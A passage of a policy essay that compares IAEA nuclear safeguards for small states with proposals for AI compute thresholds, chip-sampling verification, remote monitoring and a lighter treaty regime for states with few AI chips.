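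The terms matter because enrichment may follow. By Carlson's account, the two countries would study for two years whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If it does, they would run a joint programme; otherwise, Saudi Arabia could go ahead alone or with other partners after ten years. Now that Saudi Arabia has given up the protocol, inspectors can see what it declares. Critics of the deal worry more about what it might not declare, and even the revised protocol would have done little to help with that.

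### States without a conclusion

For years the IAEA gave states on the original text a favourable conclusion about their declared material, as it did for other states, but it stopped doing so for 2024. A table by the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, lists fifteen states without a conclusion for 2024 because of the original text, up from none for 2023. Only one of the fifteen had an Additional Protocol.

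The IAEA gave two reasons in its 2025 report to the General Conference. The first was that its ability to draw a sound conclusion was "significantly affected" without an initial report or any right to verify. The second was the "significant lapse of time" since the Board's 2005 decision.

The first reason is candid, but the agency should have given it earlier, because it was just as true in 1975, 2005 and 2023. The old conclusion had always meant almost nothing for these states, and the agency was right to stop issuing it.

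The second reason, the passage of time, has nothing to do with verification, since inspectors knew at least as much about Bhutan in 2024 as in 2006. It matters only if the agency thinks these governments have had long enough to respond, so the change is also a criticism of them.

It is harder to tell whether refusing to draw conclusions pushes states to give up the original text. Six states gave it up during 2024, and two of the remaining fifteen did so in the first half of 2025, but the agency published its first refusals only around the middle of that year. Its long-standing warnings that conclusions for these states were getting harder to draw may have helped. But states had already been giving up the text at a good pace since 2021, and Grossi's letters explain the recent changes about as well as the warnings do.

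The direct consequences for a state are small. It has broken no obligation, and there is no penalty for the missing conclusion. The missing conclusion could matter to a country that wants to buy a reactor, since suppliers and their parliaments read these findings, but such a country would soon lose its protocol anyway. For a country with no nuclear plans, the main consequence is embarrassment.

Other governments, however, can cite the missing conclusion to press these states, and in June 2026 they did. At the Board's discussion of the results for 2025, the EU (2026) recalled that the revision was more than twenty years old, noted "with concern" that the agency could draw no conclusion for the states still on the original text, and urgently called on them to update or rescind their protocols. The Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*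 (2026) makes the same request for the same reason. A diplomat pressing a small state now only has to point out that the IAEA can draw no conclusion about it, whereas before 2024 they had to explain which articles a 1974 protocol suspended.

This looks mostly like candour, with some mild pressure as a by-product. The drawback is that the IAEA uses nearly the same words for Iran, which may have enough uranium for ten bombs, and for islands that probably have none. Diplomats in Vienna know the difference, but newspaper readers may miss it. In the same statements, the EU and Australia expressed grave concern that the agency could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at Iranian facilities.

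## Can a computing threshold do for AI what the significant quantity does for nuclear material?

The IAEA has kept its significant quantity of plutonium at eight kilograms for nearly fifty years. Critics want a lower figure, but they do not expect the amount of plutonium a bomb needs to fall from one year to the next.

An AI counterpart that followed the IAEA's wording would be the approximate amount of training compute, or number of AI chips, for which the possibility of building a dangerous system cannot be excluded. Inspectors would plan their work to detect a secret training run of that size. The threshold would also need a definition of "dangerous". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, could substantially help build one that would, or could be modified into either. Governments and researchers have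 drawn up several thresholds of this general kind for different purposes.

### Lines in law and in a treaty draft

The best-known computing threshold is in the EU AI Act, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes as it stood in 2025. If a developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models and so may pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model below the threshold can still get the same label after an assessment by the EU's AI Office.

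The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to stop the race towards AI far smarter than humans, published a much stricter proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

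| Line | Source | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
| 10^24 FLOP to train a model | MIRI draft | Ban |
| 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | MIRI draft | Ban |
| 10^22 FLOP in any training run | MIRI draft | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring |
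| Chips equal to more than 16 H100s in one cluster | MIRI draft | Chips must be in a declared facility, open to monitoring |

The chip threshold follows from the others. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the main ban's limit of 10^24. The ban on further training is easier to break. Sixteen chips reach its limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, so a small group could use hardware that the draft leaves unmonitored to retrain an openly released model beyond that limit.

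Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit training compute instead. They set the threshold for the main ban slightly below the compute used for near-frontier models in mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expected models below the threshold to be safe with the methods of that time, and they wanted to leave some room for better methods. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless to them.

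Of these thresholds, MIRI's ban comes closest to the significant quantity, because MIRI set it below the scale at which it expects danger. The EU's threshold roughly tracks the most advanced models, whether or not they are dangerous. In the same year as the MIRI draft, Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's. They argued that the existing threshold would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator can study only a limited number. Neither MIRI nor Erben and colleagues claimed to know the scale at which danger begins.

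AI computing thresholds also have legal force, unlike the significant quantity, which is a planning figure. An AI treaty could well need both a legal limit and a separate, larger figure for the training runs that inspectors must not miss.

### Checking a sample of chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out the closest parallel to nuclear inspection. Chinchilla is a language model that took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the paper examines how a government could detect training runs at least that large when the chips' owner wants to hide them.

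Under the scheme, at random moments, the chip's built-in software would copy whatever part of a model's weights the chip is holding. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they make up the finished model. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip or a trusted server would keep a short fingerprint of it that can't be used to work out the weights.

For every fingerprint of a model's weights, the owner would have to produce a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would test whether that run would have produced those weights, and then whether it broke a rule. Repeating the run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors need a test that needs less and that a cheat cannot fool, which Shavit leaves as an open problem. Chip-producing countries would track who owns each chip, giving inspectors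 a list of chips and their owners.

An owner with physical access to a chip could tamper with the recording software. Inspectors would therefore visit a random sample of chips, or have them sent to a neutral site, to check their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. They would need to find only one chip from a forbidden run, just as they needed to find only one altered can in the plutonium store.

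The sampling rule from that store carries over unchanged. For a list of 1,000,000 chips and a 90% chance of detection, it gives these numbers:

| Chips in the forbidden run | Compute in 30 days at full speed | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | about 230 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | about 2,300 |
| 100 | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 22,800 |
| 16 | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | about 134,000 |

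The middle column assumes chips as fast as an H100, which does about 10^15 operations a second, though real runs get less out of their chips. When the run uses a small part of the list, the number of checks is about 2.3 times the length of the list divided by the number of chips in the run, so a run on a tenth as many chips takes about ten times as many checks. A list of a million chips is realistic. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

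Shavit made a similar estimate for the whole world. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP that inspectors should detect within 30 days of its end. That would take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check a thousand chips a year, this would need about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

The table's numbers assume that every chip is on the list and that checking a chip from a forbidden run always reveals the misuse. If a run uses 10,000 chips but only half of them are listed, 230 checks give a 68% chance of detection instead of 90%. The chance is also 68% if all the chips are listed but each check has only a 50% chance of revealing misuse. If none of the run's chips are listed, inspectors will not detect the run even if they check the entire list.

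Neither assumption is safe. When Shavit wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places governments might be unable to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden site just below that size could still pass 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days at full speed. The IAEA faced the same problem with Iraq's undeclared sites.

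AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and there is no simple way to tell which job a chip was doing. Until there is, Shavit concedes, some chips must be exempt from recording, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor. It also covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a copy of the weights from before a run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation. The owner could have stopped training at that point. Shavit thinks smaller violations may matter little, since doubling the compute improves a model only modestly.

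The scheme holds up against some obvious ways of cheating. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps, because inspectors then have more chances to sample each chip. A government could also split a run among several companies so that each contributes only a few chips, but this gives it no advantage if inspectors treat all the companies' chips as one list. Nuclear inspectors gain far less from combining the accounts of several plants. Pooling the chips requires more checks, though, and Shavit thinks it is feasible only for the largest runs.

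Later work has moved away from sampling, at least for the near term. Scher and colleagues eventually want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, but they cite a 2024 estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Their draft would therefore gather all but the smallest clusters into declared facilities, where inspectors have continuing physical access. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, addresses the chips that run finished models, a problem Shavit set aside. He cites 2025 papers by Sharma, Karvonen, Rinberg and their colleagues as a basis for detecting forbidden uses or verifying that chips run only approved models.

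### A quantity that shrinks

Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, and engineering skill determines how close a builder can get to it. The training compute needed for a given AI ability has no known minimum, and it has been falling fast as developers find better methods and data.

The compute needed to train a model to a given capability is falling, but how fast is much less certain. Scher and colleagues use a figure of three times a year, from a 2024 study. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho finds that published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, counting their margins of error. His best guess is about ten times, with an 80% range from two to fifty, though he says that guess might change from day to day. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard knowledge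 test, which implies a fall of two to five times a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of the usual estimates of algorithmic progress. It tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level on an index of ability, and its result depends on how much weight each level gets. Barnett uses a range of 3× to 60× per year.

These rates can be tried on a hypothetical dangerous ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today:

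| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^25 is enough | Until 10^24 | Until 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

In two years, on the middle estimate, a developer could train this system without exceeding MIRI's ban. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods, allowing only approved methods above 10^22 FLOP, and letting the treaty body's director lower the thresholds immediately, for thirty days. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

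Some evidence suggests that the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly if governments capped the size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger runs. Compared with an older design, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute in a tiny run and 26 times less in one thirty times larger. If most progress works this way, the growth of training runs has driven much of the fall, and a cap would remove that cause. However, the result for large runs is based on experiments about 100,000 times smaller. Ho thinks better data also explains much of the progress, and a cap on compute would do less to stop that. In one early example, developers trained a small model,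 DistilBERT, to imitate a larger one, and it kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for about 3% of the compute.

The price customers pay to use a finished AI model is easy to confuse with the compute the developer used to train it, but it doesn't directly measure that compute. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year. On a PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75% dropped from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months.

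*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that this cost falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes the fall to competition and better hardware as well as better methods. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that quality-adjusted prices only roughly halved in a year, and that the price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use many more words to reason through a task. Using the 13 in the table above would give a precise-looking result that doesn't answer the question at hand.

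Falling training needs also increase the inspectors' workload, because a forbidden run that uses a smaller share of the world's computing power takes more checks to detect. In the table of checks, a run on 10,000 of a million chips required 230. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the total stock grows at that rate while the compute needed for some dangerous ability falls tenfold in a year, inspectors looking for a run of the same length that produces the same ability would then need about 5,800 checks, 25 times as many.

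Catching only frontier runs would get easier over time. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind leading language models grows fivefold each year, twice as fast as chip sales. At those rates, the number of checks needed would drop from 230 to about 115 after a year. Shavit expected something like this and thought that frontier runs would stay detectable with few samples.

So the sampling rule can help a regulator learn about the biggest runs, but it is less and less useful for preventing anyone from gaining a particular ability, which is the aim the significant quantity serves.

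### A finished model can be copied

Nuclear accounting works because material cannot be in two places at once. Inspectors can account for chips in the same way, by keeping a register and checking whether any are missing, but this does not work for models because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

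Barnett argues that governments would have to monitor even small clusters to contain a dangerous model after training, because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Deleting the model would not be enough, because its owner could not prove to other governments that no copy remained.

This also undermines timely detection. A state that diverts plutonium still has to make it into bomb parts, which gives inspectors a little time, but a model is ready to use when training ends. Shavit's main calculation aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end, by which time the model could have been copied anywhere. He suggests inspectors could instead set their target at a fraction of the legal limit and sample continuously, to catch a run before it exceeds the limit. Under the sampling rule, a target a tenth as large requires about ten times as many checks.

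MIRI's draft avoids the delay by requiring approval before a run starts, much as the IAEA asks for a plant's design as soon as a state decides to build it. But advance approval works only for runs that somebody declares.

### Compute as a first filter

Some defenders of compute thresholds propose a more limited use for them. Erben and colleagues would use a threshold to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for closer study, then judge from that study how dangerous each one is. They advise against using a threshold to track a fixed level of ability, because better methods make that harder every year. The IAEA made a comparable shift when it began to plan inspections state by state, with the significant quantity as only one input.

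Compute suits a regulatory threshold better than the alternatives considered. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so regulators can get early notice. Outsiders such as cloud companies can in principle verify it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts all but the best-funded developers. Erben and colleagues suggest a first notice three to four weeks before training, when the developer commits its chips, and a fuller one when training ends.

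Training compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks fairly well, but it is a poor guide to any single task, and a regulator worried about biological weapons cares about particular tasks. Its link with ability has also weakened, because a model can now gain ability by reasoning for longer while in use, which adds nothing to the training total. Developers also make training data with other models, and they update their products so often that it is hard to say when a new model begins. Any definition of what counts toward the threshold also gives developers a reason to design around it.

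There is also no standard method for measuring compute. Erben and colleagues want developers to report two estimates, one based on the chips and the running time and the other on the structure of the model. A large gap between the two would be suspicious, like a gap between a nuclear plant's records and its stock. Regulators could also investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Ways to detect unreported runs include identity checks on large cloud customers, a database of big clusters and protection for whistleblowers. Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

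The EU would also have to keep revising the threshold. Better methods are a reason to lower it, since models now need less compute to reach the same ability. The regulator's limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given level of AI are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year.

When a compute threshold is used as a filter, catching a harmless model only leads to an unnecessary evaluation. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody may look at it at all. The AI Office's power to label smaller models is meant for such cases, but someone first has to notice the model.

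### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

All of this treats verification as a technical problem that better tools would ease. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay in the security magazine War on the Rocks, that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, starts from the failed talks on a complete nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not figures from seismologists. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

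He then imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above some amount of compute. Inspectors could confirm that a run stayed within its limit by looking at chip inventories, network traffic and the workloads on the chips. The same information would reveal how quickly the other country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratories work. Better analysis, including by AI, would detect more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same data. A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose still more.

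Daley doesn't measure this loop, and his history is better evidence that verification disputes are political than that they reinforce themselves. But the risk seems greater for AI than for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's compulsory inspections don't apply to the five nuclear-weapon states, whereas an AI agreement of the kind Daley describes would have to start with the two countries that have the most to hide.

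Shavit's design partly addresses the concern, since inspectors would see fingerprints from a small sample of chips and never the weights. But a series of these reports could still show how often a laboratory trains new models. Daley wants the technical body behind any agreement to measure what information each method leaks, both over repeated use and in combination with other data, and to let the inspected side check what inspectors kept. Researchers have tested a way to measure and reduce such leaks on six limited verification tasks. Daley considers it unproven that a whole system could do this against a hostile state.

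Daley still considers it defensible to monitor training compute for now, because a large run needs visible amounts of chips and power and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He treats compute as a warning sign that will need replacing as the technology changes. He also wants both sides to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden, as seismologists did for the later test ban treaty. The seismologists' group worked for two decades, but he writes that an AI version would need short cycles that its members can revise as they go.

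## What would a lighter AI treaty regime for small states have to keep?

Daley's imagined agreement has two parties, the United States and China. A wider treaty would also need rules for states that own few AI chips and train no large models. If these states had the same duties as the United States and China, inspectors would spend much of their time checking university computer rooms. But an exemption modelled on the 1974 protocol would leave inspectors unable to tell which states were really small.

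### Is the IAEA the right model?

In mid-2023 academics, companies and public figures, including the UN Secretary-General and the Pope, called for an "IAEA for AI", and critics soon attacked the idea. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) answers the three main criticisms and proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, share the benefits of the technology.

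Some critics argue that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that the most advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of each new model will show how serious the threat is. He concedes that scientists have reached no consensus, especially about future models. A treaty that limits training in advance needs agreement about those models before anyone builds them.

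Others object that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh. Belfield replies that training AI takes huge, expensive equipment, as enriching uranium in centrifuges does. He is right about training, but his reply does not cover finished models, which anyone can copy. It also assumes that the largest training runs will keep growing. He writes that large gains in algorithms, or in training spread over many sites, would make his proposals much less compelling, and the compute needed for a given ability is already falling several-fold a year.

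Belfield answers the remaining criticism, that the IAEA itself has failed, by saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. He adds that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to it. The Small Quantities Protocol has a mixed record, since no state is known to have hidden a weapons programme behind it, but the work of fixing it is still unfinished after twenty years. An AI agency this slow would still be correcting its first exemption long after the chips it was written for had become obsolete.

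Belfield also describes a rival design, an International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. It would certify each country's regulator, as the international aviation body does, whereas an agency like the IAEA would inspect companies and computer clusters directly. Certification puts the work on the national regulator, which may barely exist in a small state, while direct inspection puts more of it on the international body.

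Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no side on an IAEA for AI. She goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and judges how feasible each would be for AI, considering the technology, the institutions, the politics and the time it would take. She discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
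| Database of public information | Public collection of news, research papers, company announcements and chip shipping data | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | Developers publish more about compute use, outside audits and misuse | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low |

Krawec rates the hardware list low because it requires a central body with the power to demand it. Once a treaty created such a body, the list would be one of the easier tools to use, at least for a state with a few clusters. The database would also suit small states, because it requires nothing from their governments. IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day updating their version.

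Krawec mentions the Small Quantities Protocol but leaves it outside her study.

### The revised protocol, clause by clause

The AI column below is the author's own, based on an analogy with the revised protocol of 2005. No government or researcher seems to have proposed it.

| Revised protocol | AI counterpart | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report on all nuclear material | List of all AI chips above a small minimum, with type, number, site and owner | A state claims the lighter status and nobody can check |
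| Yearly report on imports and exports | Yearly report on chips bought, sold, moved abroad or scrapped | The list goes out of date |
| Report of a loss without delay | Report of missing chips within days | Chips disappear through resale |
| Ad hoc and special inspections, but no routine ones | Standing right to visit listed sites, and other sites for cause | Inspectors have a list they cannot verify |
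| Notice as soon as the state decides to build a facility | Notice as soon as the state approves a large data centre | Inspectors first hear of the centre when it is nearly finished |
| Exemption ends automatically | Lighter status ends automatically | A state goes on claiming to be small |

Compiling the initial list would be harder than it sounds. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2013) warns that all states are likely to have some nuclear material, because hospitals shield radiotherapy machines with depleted uranium, typically 10 to 600 kilograms per application. AI chips are also spread among hospitals, banks, weather services and universities. A minimum size would keep the list short. For example, MIRI's draft treaty requires clusters of more than 16 H100s to be in declared facilities.

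Inspectors could compare the list with the sellers' records, as the IAEA does with uranium exports. This might work better for chips. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. The comparison would fail once a buyer resold the chips, so the list would need the yearly update and the reports of losses.

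The IAEA's rule on notice of new facilities is harder to copy for data centres. Its revised text requires a state to give notice when it decides to build a nuclear facility, which works because governments license reactors and so know when they have authorised one. A private company may need only ordinary planning permission for a data centre, and it can put AI chips into an existing building. A treaty state would therefore need a national law requiring companies to tell it before they commit to a large number of chips.

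The last clause should end a state's lighter terms without anybody's consent once the state stops qualifying. When a state stops qualifying for the nuclear protocol, the IAEA notifies it and asks it to rescind the protocol, but the protocol ceases to operate even if the state refuses. According to the IAEA, a state can also stop qualifying without acquiring anything, because changes in technology may make its impure uranium suitable for making fuel, and that uranium then counts towards the limit. An AI treaty would need to apply such a rule much more often. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell tenfold in a year, a limit of 10,000 chips would have to fall to 1,000 to give the same protection.

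### How small is small?

The nuclear limit for plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity, which leaves a wide margin. The same margin for AI would produce a very low limit. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, takes about 1,300 H100s running at full speed for ninety days, so the limit would be about 160 chips. For 10^26 FLOP, it would be about 1,600.

One well-equipped university could exceed the lower figure. To exempt more states, a treaty could set a higher limit for the whole state and a separate limit for each site, since chips in different cities are harder to use together. This would weaken the margin and make it important to know whether sites are connected, because linked clusters can in principle train one model.

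### A worked example

A hypothetical state has 5,000 H100s in twenty university clusters of 250 each. The treaty limits the lighter status to states with at most 10,000 chips in total and 1,000 at any one site or group of linked sites. The state qualifies as long as the clusters are not linked. At full speed, a single cluster would need about fifteen months to reach 10^25 FLOP, while all twenty working together would need 23 days.

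The government then approves a data centre for 100,000 chips, which a foreign company will build and rent out. The first chips go in 24 months later.

| Time | Event | Rules modelled on the original text | Rules modelled on the revised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before approval | 5,000 chips in use | Yearly report on imports and exports; no list, no visits | Full list; inspectors may visit all twenty clusters |
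| Month 0 | Government approves the data centre | No duty to tell anyone | Notice due, lighter status ends, design goes to the inspectorate |
| Month 6 | Building work under way | No right to visit | Inspectors can compare the site with the design |
| Month 18 | Six months before the first chips | Notice due | Inspectorate has known for 18 months |
| Month 24 | First chips go in | Lighter status ends; inspectors may visit for the first time | Chips arrive at a site that inspectors know |

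Under the original rules the inspectorate would learn of the data centre 18 months later. Six months' notice might still be enough to arrange visits, but probably not to negotiate and install monitoring equipment. The delay matters because the finished centre could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours at full speed.

The advantage of early notice depends on how long the project takes. If the chips went in nine months after approval, the original rules would require notice in month 3, so early notice would come only three months sooner. Companies can fill an existing building faster than a state can build a reactor, so for some AI projects early notice would add little. The initial list and the right to visit would then matter more. Without them, nobody could establish whether the twenty clusters were linked, and if they were, the state would never have qualified for the lighter rules.

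If the government deliberately said nothing, it would break no rule under the original model until month 18, even if satellite images showed the building. Under the revised model, it would be in breach from the day of approval, and inspectors could use the images to justify a special inspection.

### Computing for rent

A state with no AI developers can still matter, because developers elsewhere can use its chips over the internet. Nuclear material has no close parallel to this, because anyone who wants to use plutonium must have it. The protocol counts the material in a state's territory regardless of who owns it, and an AI version could count chips the same way. That count would show how much computing power a state hosts, but not who uses it. It would also miss a government that owns no chips but rents 50,000 abroad.

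Rented computing is already a large business. According to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), Chinese firms dominate the rental market for computing power in Southeast Asia because US export controls restrict the advanced chips they can buy at home. The controls covered chip shipments but not remote use.

The best-known case is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that sells Chinese firms computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, some of them in Malaysia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the United States also suspects it of diverting Nvidia chips into China. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026 Singapore confirmed it had investigated possible false declarations about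 servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia. That month Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced US-controlled chips to have a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, other countries under US arms embargoes, or Macau. The rule also applies if only the parent company is based there. BIS (2026), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

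The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At full speed, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about fifteen days. Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

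Several details of the rule would be useful in a treaty. It adds up the capacity of linked data centres, defined as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A treaty would need the same test for the twenty university clusters. The rule also covers changes of use, so a data centre that first served local customers needs a licence before its chips are used to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Exporters cannot rely on the usual de minimis provisions, which exempt foreign products with only a small share of US content. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

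A treaty might be fairer than the rule, which also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but generally exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor nearby can import without one. The host countries did not negotiate these terms.

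Southeast Asian states are already feeling the effects. Nvidia told its partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of high-performance chips. By then, two years had passed since the US investigation began.

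In addition to the protocol's clauses, the lighter AI regime would therefore need a duty on the host state to report who rents large amounts of computing. This duty would not burden a state with only small clusters, because it would have no large customers to report.

### Watching from a distance

Inspectors could not stay permanently in every country that hosts a data centre, and past treaties suggest they would not need to. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 Uppsala University analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring, such as cameras, seals and automatic data transmission, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other.

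This may partly reflect what the inspectorates were watching, since the IAEA monitors civilian plants that run for decades, where cameras are useful. The comparison also doesn't show that remote monitoring caught more violations. But data centres resemble those plants because they stay in one place and run day and night. The analysis recommends constant monitoring of computing, with visits when something looks wrong. It began as a two-day research exercise, so its proposals are a starting point.

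This suggests that under a lighter regime, small clusters would need only the list and an occasional visit, and remote monitoring would begin when a state lost the lighter status. Some of the monitoring would need no equipment on site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want to use data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, so a hidden data centre of that size would be conspicuous on a small country's grid and harder to notice in China or Texas.

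The analysis also warns that governments have historically avoided demanding special inspections when the suspected state had a powerful patron. A small state that hosts computing for a great power would have such a patron. The three researchers would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Agreeing on what counts as unusual would be harder, since the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

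### What it would cost, and who might stay out

Even light duties need staff. According to the IAEA's guide, a state with a Small Quantities Protocol might have only two people with primary responsibility for safeguards, and both may have other jobs. Two people could probably keep a list of twenty clusters, but they would struggle to oversee a centre of 100,000 chips, and approving that centre would bring the full duties into force at once. The IAEA advises states in this position to seek training, legal help and an advisory visit. An AI treaty should fund this help before the first chips arrive.

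Hiring would be difficult for everyone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies. A ministry in a poor country can offer much less than either.

The officials who report to inspectors may also lack independence. The IAEA recommends that the safeguards authority be separate from any body that promotes nuclear technology. In a small state that wants foreign investment, the officials who report a data centre might work for the minister who persuaded the company to build it. An international inspectorate would depend less on these officials if it received the same information from chip sellers.

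States with no AI industry can fairly object that they did not create the risk. Belfield expects international regulation of the most advanced AI to focus on five to ten of the largest companies. If rules for those companies and the chip makers were enough, small states would need no duties. But they may not be enough, because a company can rent computing wherever the rules are weakest. The alternative to a modest duty on the host state is probably more rules like the American one, which place heavier burdens on that state and are imposed without consulting it.

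Some governments would still stay out, perhaps because no official was responsible for answering the letter, as with the nuclear protocol. A state that stayed out would be harmless while it had no chips, but the treaty would make that state more attractive to a company that wanted to avoid inspection.

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips. The IAEA never had so strong an incentive to offer the smallest states, because most of them didn't want a reactor. The agreement would work only while few countries make advanced chips and those countries cooperate, and it could shut out governments that are just slow to regulate. Certification would therefore have to be easy for them. A state that wanted 200 chips for its university could qualify by filing a list, sending one report a year and agreeing to occasional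 visits.

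## Should small AI developers be exempt?

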